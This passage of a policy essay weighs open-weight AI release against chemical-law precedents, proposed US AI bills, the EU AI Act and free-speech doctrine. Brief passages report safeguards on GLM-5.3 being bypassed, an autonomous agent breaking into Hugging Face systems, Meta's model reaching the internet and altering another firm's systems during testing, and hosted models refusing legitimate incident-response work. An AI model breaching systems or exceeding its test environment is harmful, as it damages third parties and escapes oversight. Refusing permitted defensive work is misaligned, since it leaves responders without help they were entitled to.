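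The example so far treats society as one party, but only some people can get round a restriction. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically, distinguishing between sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

Commey compares four policies:

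- controlled access, through hosting or a restricted list of users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
- open weights with default safeguards
- open weights with minimal restrictions

Social welfare under each policy is the benefits minus the harm, both discounted over time, minus a one-time irreversibility cost, I. The baseline sets I at 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones. I covers the losses expected because nobody can recall the copies, and ordinary misuse is counted separately. Controlled systems can also have an irreversibility cost, for example if someone breaks into the provider or political interests capture it, and Commey varies this cost in later runs.

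The analyst chooses the irreversibility cost, I, as an input. The model doesn't calculate quasi-option value, because nobody in it learns during a delay whether the weights are dangerous. A user who wants to count that value has to include it in I.

Commey assumes that under restriction each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ. At the baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. A group's discounted time with access is:

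A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Here ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. With this value, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.90. Because A rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when their λ is higher than the defenders'. Adversaries might steal weights, use a foreign release or buy access through intermediaries, but a small hospital's IT department could not realistically do any of these.

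That doesn't make release the better policy. Over t years, release adds to a group's capability in proportion to e^(−λt), the probability that the group would not have found a substitute by then, where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, this is 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders at the baseline rates over one year. For opportunistic attackers it is close to 1, because they have almost no other way of getting the capability. If the rate is instead 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

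With everything else fixed, the faster adversaries find substitutes, the stronger the case for release. In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives a substitution speed above which release is better than controlled access. But if opportunistic misuse or the irreversibility cost is large enough, no such threshold exists, and controlled access remains the better choice however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

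The defender-first window is closest in spirit to the two-period example, since it uses delay to get something done. It gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time τ. If defenders deploy at rate μ, the probability of this is:

P = [μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)]

The symbol λ_S is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If that rate is 4 and defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5, then for a one-year window the first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so P is about 0.11. Even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. At Commey's baseline rates, where defenders deploy at 2.5, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If adversaries needed only six months on average to find a substitute, that would fall to about 55%. Commey points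 out that AISI's lag can't simply be used as the adversaries' average time, because the release date of a comparable model differs from the date on which a particular group can use it.

Anthropic tried a window of this kind when it limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had brought strong abilities of the same kind to the public. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this comparison, but the head start seems to have been real.

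However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked backwards from the fixes to an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A regulator would therefore measure a window's success better by counting the systems that have the fix than by counting the vulnerabilities found.

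Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights gave the highest welfare in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey says these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones, where safeguarded weights are best in 33.4%. Within the main set, the share for controlled access rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grow.

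In the baseline case, a window of 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey capped the window at two years and, because the result is close to that cap, warns against treating it as advice. None of the model's inputs comes from measurement. The model is more useful for identifying what a release review would have to find out, starting with how quickly each group could get a substitute and how many attackers could act only if the weights were public.

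### Marginal risk and the industry's case

Supporters of open weights usually argue from marginal risk. Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with arguing that assessors must measure an open model's risk against that of its substitutes. In 2024, NTIA turned this idea into three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and from technologies such as search engines, and beyond what already published weights make possible.

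NTIA therefore concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including the lag between closed and open models, and prepare to act. It also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

The marginal-risk test prevents a regulator from blaming a model for harm that would happen anyway. In the two-period example, the test amounts to estimating q. But it can miss the accumulation that Bengio and colleagues warned of, because each release changes the baseline for the next. To catch this, a regulator could also compare each model with the baseline from a fixed earlier date.

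On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts. The signatories stress access, competition and independence from any one provider. They concede that developers lose control of released weights, but say that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that relying on a few closed models creates a small number of points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or drive innovation overseas.

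EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported that more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined, although they offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign. Both sides have commercial interests. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* ties Microsoft's support to its cloud business, which can earn money from running anyone's model. Companies that sell access to closed models gain from restrictions on free alternatives.

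Some evidence supports the argument about defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Commey, the response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with its own copy of GLM-5.2. This is a single incident, and a provider could also have solved the problem by exempting vetted responders, but it shows that a restriction can fail the people it is meant to protect when they need help.

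The letter covers attackers who have no substitute in less detail. Security experts told CyberScoop that low-level criminals, who previously lacked the skill or resources for serious attacks, would be among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools. These are Commey's opportunistic attackers, who gain nearly the full capability from a release. Default safeguards may deter some of them, even though experts can remove the safeguards, which is why safeguarded weights do so much better than unrestricted ones in Commey's results.

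Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, offers a more exact test than the letter. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) would allow publication by default and place duties on developers, distributors, product builders and users according to what each controls. A government could block a release only with clear evidence both that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he expected that one eventually would.

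The second condition is a sensible use of q, since a ban achieves little if it only moves the release to another country. The demand for clear evidence is harder to accept, since it may come only after publication. In the two-period example, waiting is the better choice at a 20% chance of disaster, which is well short of clear evidence.

### Precaution and the risks it brings

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to waiting for proof. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is weaker than people often suppose, because it covers only measures that are worth their cost. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

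The case for precaution with model weights rests partly on how slowly defenders adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls that overstated and says developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. In Commey's terms, Papadatos thinks μ is low. A low μ also makes the defender-first window less effective, so someone who shares this view has reason to prefer longer control to a brief head start.

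The public release of GLM-5.3 is an early test of such warnings. Nathan Lambert, who writes in support of open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, because little seemed to have changed after GLM-5.3. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but admits being nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also stresses that an attacker needs several things besides a software flaw.

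People are learning how dangerous GLM-5.3 is from the effects of its release. Hanemann's distinction matters here because this information will help with decisions about later models but cannot help with this one. Even if the release causes little harm, that would be weak evidence about biological risks, because society cannot issue a patch for a biological threat within days.

Cass Sunstein's objection to precaution, familiar from the PFAS debate, is that regulation creates risks of its own. If a principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids restricting open models as well as releasing them, because a restriction might leave hospitals without defensive tools or put too much power in a few hands. The principle then gives no direction, and people who think it does are usually considering the risks on only one side.

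This objection defeats the strong versions of the principle. It is weaker against quasi-option value, which accounts for the benefits lost by waiting and for irreversible harm on both sides. The OECD chapter uses climate policy as an example. Delay may avoid wasting money that can't be recovered, but the warming that occurs in the meantime may also be irreversible.

Concentrated power is the most serious lasting harm from withholding weights. If only a few companies and governments can use the most capable models, they may gain advantages in money, knowledge and influence that persist after the restriction ends. Commey notes that a developer can profit from controlled access even if it provides no security, and so may favour more restriction than is good for society. A company may also restrict too little, publishing weights to undercut a competitor while others suffer the harm from misuse.

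In the two-period example, waiting beats publishing by only 2, so publishing would be the better choice if delay caused lasting harm greater than 2. In practice, the harm depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts. A three-month delay for testing extends the leading companies' advantage by about three months, and the developer can still publish afterwards. A permanent licensing system that only the largest companies can afford might shape the market for decades, as Buytaert fears. Concentrated power is therefore a strong objection to open-ended control, but a much weaker one to a short delay with a fixed end date and a list of tests to complete by then.

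## Deciding who must prove safety before release

A short delay for testing does not determine who must produce the results or what happens if they are inconclusive. Lawyers call the duty to supply evidence the burden of production. The side that loses if the evidence is inconclusive bears the burden of persuasion.

The two-period example shows why the burden of persuasion matters. Publishing at once was the best choice only if the chance that the model was dangerous was below about 17%. Suppose the regulator can block a model only by showing that it is more likely than not to be dangerous. A model with a 40% chance of being dangerous is then released, although publishing it is worth −8 and waiting is worth 6. If the developer must instead show that the chance is below 5%, a model with a 10% chance is withheld, although publishing it is worth 13 and waiting only 9. The lenient rule loses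 14, compared with 4 for the strict rule, which still lets the developer publish later.

### TSCA and the burden on the regulator

The 1976 version of TSCA put nearly all of the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress let the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay there without review, a practice known as grandfathering. To make a new chemical, a company had to notify the agency at least 90 days in advance and hand over any safety data it had, but it did not have to generate new data. If the agency did nothing within the review period, production could begin.

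Companies had little reason to run tests under this rule, since a bad result could only hurt them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists mostly had to predict a chemical's hazards from those of similar, better-known chemicals. Even so, these limited reviews led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by then.

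Oversight of existing chemicals was weaker. Before the agency could order a company to test one, it had to go through a formal rulemaking and find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. Often it needed the test data to make that finding. According to GAO, the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in a quarter of a century, and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

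Asbestos was one of the five. The agency spent ten years on a rule, completed in 1989, that would have phased out almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule.

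Nobody in the case seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer. The agency lost because TSCA required it to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and it had compared a total ban only with doing nothing. The judges wanted it to start with the milder options in the statute, such as warning labels, and work upwards, showing why each was inadequate. They also faulted the agency for not properly assessing the dangers of asbestos substitutes, and they looked at the cost of each product ban separately. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have saved three lives over 13 years for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million a life.

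Parts of this criticism were fair. A regulator should know whether a substitute is worse than the product it bans, and some of the bans were poor value. But the court required so much analysis that the agency didn't ban another existing chemical under the same section of the law for the next quarter-century. If ten years of work could not support a ban on asbestos, there was little point in trying to ban a chemical that scientists understood less well.

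Congress rewrote the law in 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency now considers cost only when it chooses a restriction. It can order tests directly instead of writing a rule for each chemical, and it must review existing chemicals in order of priority, with legal deadlines.

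The change for new chemicals was larger. At least on paper, missing data now count against the manufacturer. A company can no longer begin production just because the agency has not responded; it must wait for a decision. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If the agency lacks enough information to judge, it must impose whatever restrictions are needed to guard against the risk, up to a prohibition, until better data arrive.

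In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that US companies still imported. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to stop using it. Opponents challenged the new rule in the Fifth Circuit too. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks.

The 2016 framework remains the basis of the law in 2026, though in September 2025 the EPA proposed a narrower way of evaluating existing chemicals. The agency's authority to charge companies fees that fund part of its reviews was due to expire at the end of September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Industry has used the debate over renewal to press for easier approval of new chemicals.

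The 1976 arrangement would work even worse for open weights than it did for asbestos. An agency that wins its case after ten years can still stop further production of a chemical, but a ban on publishing a model's weights would by then be too late to prevent their release. TSCA's treatment of new chemicals since 2016 is a better starting point because the agency decides before production begins.

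### REACH and the duty to supply data

The EU chose a different arrangement in 2006. Article 5 of REACH has the heading "No data, no market", and it applies to old and new chemicals alike. Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The amount of data depends on the tonnage:

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the registration adds |
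|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties and basic hazard tests |
| 10 to 100 | More toxicity tests and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | Longer studies, including tests on repeated exposure |
| 1,000 or more | The fullest set, including long-term effects |

Companies could keep selling existing chemicals while they prepared their registrations. The first deadline, for most of the highest-volume substances, was in 2010, the next was in 2013, and the last was in May 2018, eleven years after the regulation took effect. By then 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances. Firms that sell the same substance must register it jointly and share the results of animal tests, so that they don't each repeat the tests.

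Before the law passed, the European Commission estimated the direct cost to industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years. The agency's fees were a small part of this. Under the original 2008 schedule, a company registering alone paid €1,600 in the lowest tier and €31,000 in the highest. A single long-term animal study can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Small firms got large fee reductions, but laboratories charge them the same prices as large firms.

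REACH produced far more information than TSCA had, but the information was often incomplete because ECHA doesn't judge a registration before the product goes on sale. ECHA has three weeks (longer around the early deadlines) to check that the required parts are there. Under Article 20, this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. If ECHA doesn't object in that time, the company may go ahead.

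The agency examines files closely only later, and only some of them. Around the time of the last deadline, it was finding gaps in important safety information in roughly seven in ten of its detailed checks. That share overstates the problem across all registrations because the agency picks files that look doubtful. But when German federal agencies screened the files for the highest-volume chemicals more systematically, they still found about a third of the files clearly deficient.

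ECHA can require a company to supply a missing study, and national authorities can enforce the request. More of the chemical enters the environment during the years of delay, but sales can still stop afterwards. If a developer could publish model weights after submitting a file that nobody had read, a later check like ECHA's would come too late to prevent the release. A release rule can therefore borrow REACH's "no data, no market" principle only if someone examines the data before publication.

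Tonnage also has no good equivalent for model weights. A factory making 5 tonnes of a chemical can move to a higher tier when it makes 50, and do the additional tests then. Once a model's weights are released, the number of copies can go from one to a million without any further decision by the developer, so all the tests have to come before release.

### Where the AI proposals fall

As of early December 2026, the proposals before the US Congress range from close to the 1976 TSCA to stricter than REACH. Two of the strongest came out in the first week of the month. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, December 3). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All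 three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Requiring approval puts both burdens on the developer, who cannot release the model without it. Of the three timings, this is the most suitable for open weights but also the most intrusive. Much depends on whether the regulator must decide by a fixed date.

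The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy wants developers to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This amounts to a burden of production. The draft goes further, because a developer could present evidence of its safety work and still fail to meet the standards.

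Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. AISI measured that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. If that lag continued, open models would match today's best closed models 11 to 14 months before the main rules began, and would keep improving until then. The delay would in effect grandfather all of those models, much as TSCA did for existing chemicals in 1976.

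The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent evaluators and has no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could still block a model but, with no standard to cite, would have to explain what makes the model dangerous. This resembles TSCA's treatment of existing chemicals since 2016, in which the agency has real powers but has to build each case itself.

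Hashim and colleagues don't discuss open weights, and the wording of such laws can easily fail to cover them. The original bill, in Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a "frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a stranger uses downloaded weights in an attack, the definition applies only if publishing the weights counts as deployment.

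California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, avoids this doubt by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights clearly qualifies. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 Senate bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a covered model, expressly including open-source release, unless they were complying with a federal evaluation programme. They would have had to supply code, training data and weights on request. This is close to "no data, no market", since release would have depended on taking part in the programme.

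Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is at the other end of the scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

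To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that the draft bill does not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

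This is much like the EPA's position in 1991. The agency must produce a detailed case, a sceptical court reviews all of it, and uncertainty favours the product. Imminence is an especially awkward test for model weights. When weights are published, the danger may be a moderate chance that somebody will misuse the model within a few years. A court could reasonably find that this danger is not imminent, and by the time it became imminent, an order would come too late. The draft's evaluators would assess developers periodically, but nothing in the published accounts indicates that they would assess each release.

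After the June shutdown of its two models, Anthropic had reasons to want a court involved. The company has defended its draft bill as sensible policy, but *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its head of federal affairs said the language overriding state laws would change. Congress could still keep a right to be heard in court without requiring a test as demanding as imminence.

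Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, draws on Reuters' reporting to describe a plan that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. The government could block a release, and the company would have to challenge the decision in federal court to publish the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would instead have to go to court to stop the release. This difference might only delay one side by a few months for an ordinary product, but it could decide the outcome for model weights.

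### The voluntary review and the EU's exemption

The United States already has a form of pre-release review, a voluntary federal programme for frontier models set up by executive order (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The programme is secretive, but it apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy also considers the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses has to worry about export controls.

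Meta's plans show how odd the exclusion is. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's configuration mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this in August, weeks after the model went on sale. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy understands it, 1.1 would qualify for review but 1.2 would not, even though 1.2 is the one Meta could never withdraw.

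Because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, there is reason to test what the model can do without them, which requires a different test from the one for a hosted product. Some people instead defend the exclusion by arguing that removable safeguards make testing pointless. MacCarthy correctly replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but this is a weaker answer because it understates the difference. The provider of a closed model can respond when people get around its safeguards.

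The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts providers of open models from some duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission interprets the licence condition strictly in its guidelines, so a model that people may use only for research doesn't qualify.

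The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". Whether a model falls into this category depends on its capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training compute exceeds a set amount. Providers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the condition for this category.

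The EU AI Act requires less paperwork for ordinary open models because openness is a benefit, but it does not exempt the most capable models on that basis. The principle is sensible, but the Act does not require the Commission to approve even a systemic-risk model before its developer publishes it. The developer does its own assessment, as a chemical company does under REACH. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission a safety report around the time they put a model on the market.

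The Commission's powers to enforce these rules were set to start in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. These powers include ordering a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which is much less effective for released weights than for a hosted service. The EU has therefore adopted the part of REACH that gets companies to produce information, but also the weakness that officials might not examine that information until after release.

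The table places the proposals side by side. The comparisons with chemical law are inferences.

| Rule | Who does the testing | What stops a release | Nearest chemical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | TSCA for new chemicals since 2016, but stricter |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Failure to meet standards, or a Commerce order | TSCA for new chemicals since 2016 |
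| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government order | TSCA for existing chemicals since 2016 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who may take payment from the developer | A court order, after proof of imminent risk | TSCA for existing chemicals before 2016 |
| US voluntary review | Details not public, and open weights apparently excluded | Informal pressure | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The developer | Commission action, usually after release | REACH registration |

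### Small developers, delay and capture

Safety testing has a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. REACH addresses this with tonnage tiers and lower fees. The original FRONTIER Act also places lighter duties on smaller developers, according to the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor. An earlier draft of the same legislation, the Great American AI Act, did not cover developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

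A developer's revenue is a poor guide to the danger of its open weights. A laboratory with rich investors may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, then give it away and earn almost nothing. A capability threshold would protect small developers better than a revenue threshold, since hardly any of them train a model near the frontier from scratch. The government could pay for the tests of the few that do. A university spin-off would still lose some time, especially if the review had no deadline.

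TSCA's history gives good reason to worry about missed deadlines. The law has always allowed 90 days for reviewing a new chemical, with limited extensions. After 2016, when the EPA had to make an explicit decision on every notice, it usually missed that deadline. Congress partly anticipated this and requires the agency to refund the company's fee when it is late, but the refund is small compared with the cost of a delayed product, and the company still has to wait.

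The same could happen with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for a review by CAISI and concludes that the review would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. Understaffed reviewers must either approve models that they have barely examined or delay ones that are probably safe. But there are far fewer AI products to review than the 21,551 substances in chemical law. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The number would still be small if the Chinese developers and a few others were added.

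Independence also matters because of the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Large companies might use the rules to keep out competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI, which mostly sells access to closed models, openly supported licensing for powerful models a few years ago. Companies might also weaken the tests. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify their own competence and take fees from the laboratories, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects auditors in such a market to compete by being cheap and undemanding.

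The incomplete REACH files support Bullock's worry. Companies chose and paid for the studies, and many left gaps until someone checked. Government testers would remove the commercial incentive, and published standards would make it harder to tailor a rule to one company's product. TSCA also favoured incumbents in a less obvious way. Congress had new chemicals reviewed but left old ones alone, which gave companies a reason to keep selling old substances that might have been worse. A review that ignored the widely used models already in circulation would similarly favour their developers, though reviewers could at least compare a new model with those models.

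If the government does the testing, an administration could hold up a model for political reasons or to help a favoured company. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice also warns that the FRONTIER Act's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. That concern is weaker for open weights, because the developer is about to publish its most valuable file anyway and mainly needs protection for its training data and methods.

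### Whether licensing publication restricts free speech

Unlike a chemical company selling a solvent, a developer who publishes model weights in the United States might claim a constitutional right to do so. US courts are deeply suspicious of any law that requires official permission before publishing, which they call a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against such restraints.

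Courts have extended some of this protection to software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to put encryption code online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1999, treating the source code as speech and the licence as a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

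Model weights are less clearly speech than source code is. Programmers write and read source code, but no person writes a model's weights, and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. Still, researchers do study weights and publish them partly so that others can check their work. Even if weights are speech, the government may have more room to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It applied a less strict test because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.

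Judges have sometimes accepted irreversibility as an argument for restraint. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could cause catastrophic and permanent harm. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. This illustrates q, the chance that someone else publishes first.

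*Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016) is an even closer parallel. The State Department required a company to get approval before putting files for 3D-printed guns online, and the company asked for permission to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused, because a temporary limit on speech would end if the company eventually won, while the files would stay online even if it lost. The court did not decide whether the approval rule was constitutional, but its reasoning is almost exactly the argument for quasi-option value.

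If weights do have strong protection, the Constitution largely determines who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a licensing system only with strict procedural safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove the case, any restraint before the hearing must be brief, and a final decision must come promptly. An approval system with no deadline would probably fail this test. The Senate plan might also fail, because it leaves it to the company to sue.

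Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman* because the department has to go to court, but it lacks a brief automatic pause. A rule could combine the two by requiring the developer to submit its test results and then wait, say, 60 days. Within that time, the government would either clear the weights or ask a court to stop publication. If it went to court, the pause would continue until a quick ruling. The developer would carry the burden of production, which REACH shows is workable, and the government would carry the burden of persuasion. During the wait, the developer could still publish research about the model and offer a hosted version if that passed its own review.

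The main uncertainty would then be how much danger the government had to prove. Two justices in the Pentagon Papers case would have required that disclosure "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. If a court applied that standard to weights, the government could demand the tests but would rarely be able to act on them. If the court treated weights as mainly functional, as the Second Circuit treated the DVD program, a well-documented and serious chance of catastrophe might be enough.

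## Setting the criteria that trigger a review

Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and no agency could give them all a 60-day review. Officials need a way to pick the few that deserve one before anybody has studied them closely. Chemical regulators had the same problem with tens of thousands of substances and dealt with it mainly by choosing properties that a laboratory can measure and setting numerical thresholds for them.

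### The cut-offs in chemical law

The Stockholm Convention's *Annex D* lists what a government must show when it proposes a chemical for global control. The chemical must persist, build up in living things and travel far, and there must be evidence of harm. Annex XIII of REACH sets the EU's thresholds for PBT substances (persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic) and vPvB substances (very persistent and very bioaccumulative). The table compares the two annexes and adds the insecticide dieldrin as a test case.

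| Property | Stockholm, Annex D | EU, PBT | EU, vPvB | Dieldrin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | Over 60 days in the sea, or 40 in fresh or estuarine water | Over 60 days | Not needed, since soil is enough |
| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | Over 120 days | Over 180 days | About 5 years |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | Over 180 days in the sea, or 120 in fresh or estuarine water | Over 180 days | Not needed |
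| Build-up in aquatic life | Factor over 5,000 | Factor over 2,000 | Factor over 5,000 | Over 10,000 in some fish |
| Long-range transport | Found far from its source, or likely to get there | No test | No test | Found in the Arctic |
| Harm | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data pointing to it | Long-term effects on aquatic life below 0.01 mg per litre, or a listed health hazard | No test | Kills some fish below 0.01 mg per litre |

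A chemical has to exceed the half-life limit in only one medium. The factor in the fourth row is the bioconcentration factor, the chemical's concentration in an organism divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. If nobody has measured it, Annex D accepts a log Kow above 5, meaning the chemical dissolves over 100,000 times more readily in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, than in water. For chemicals that travel mainly by air, Annex D also requires a half-life in air of more than two days. The health hazards listed in the EU column include cancer, damage to reproduction and organ damage from repeated exposure.

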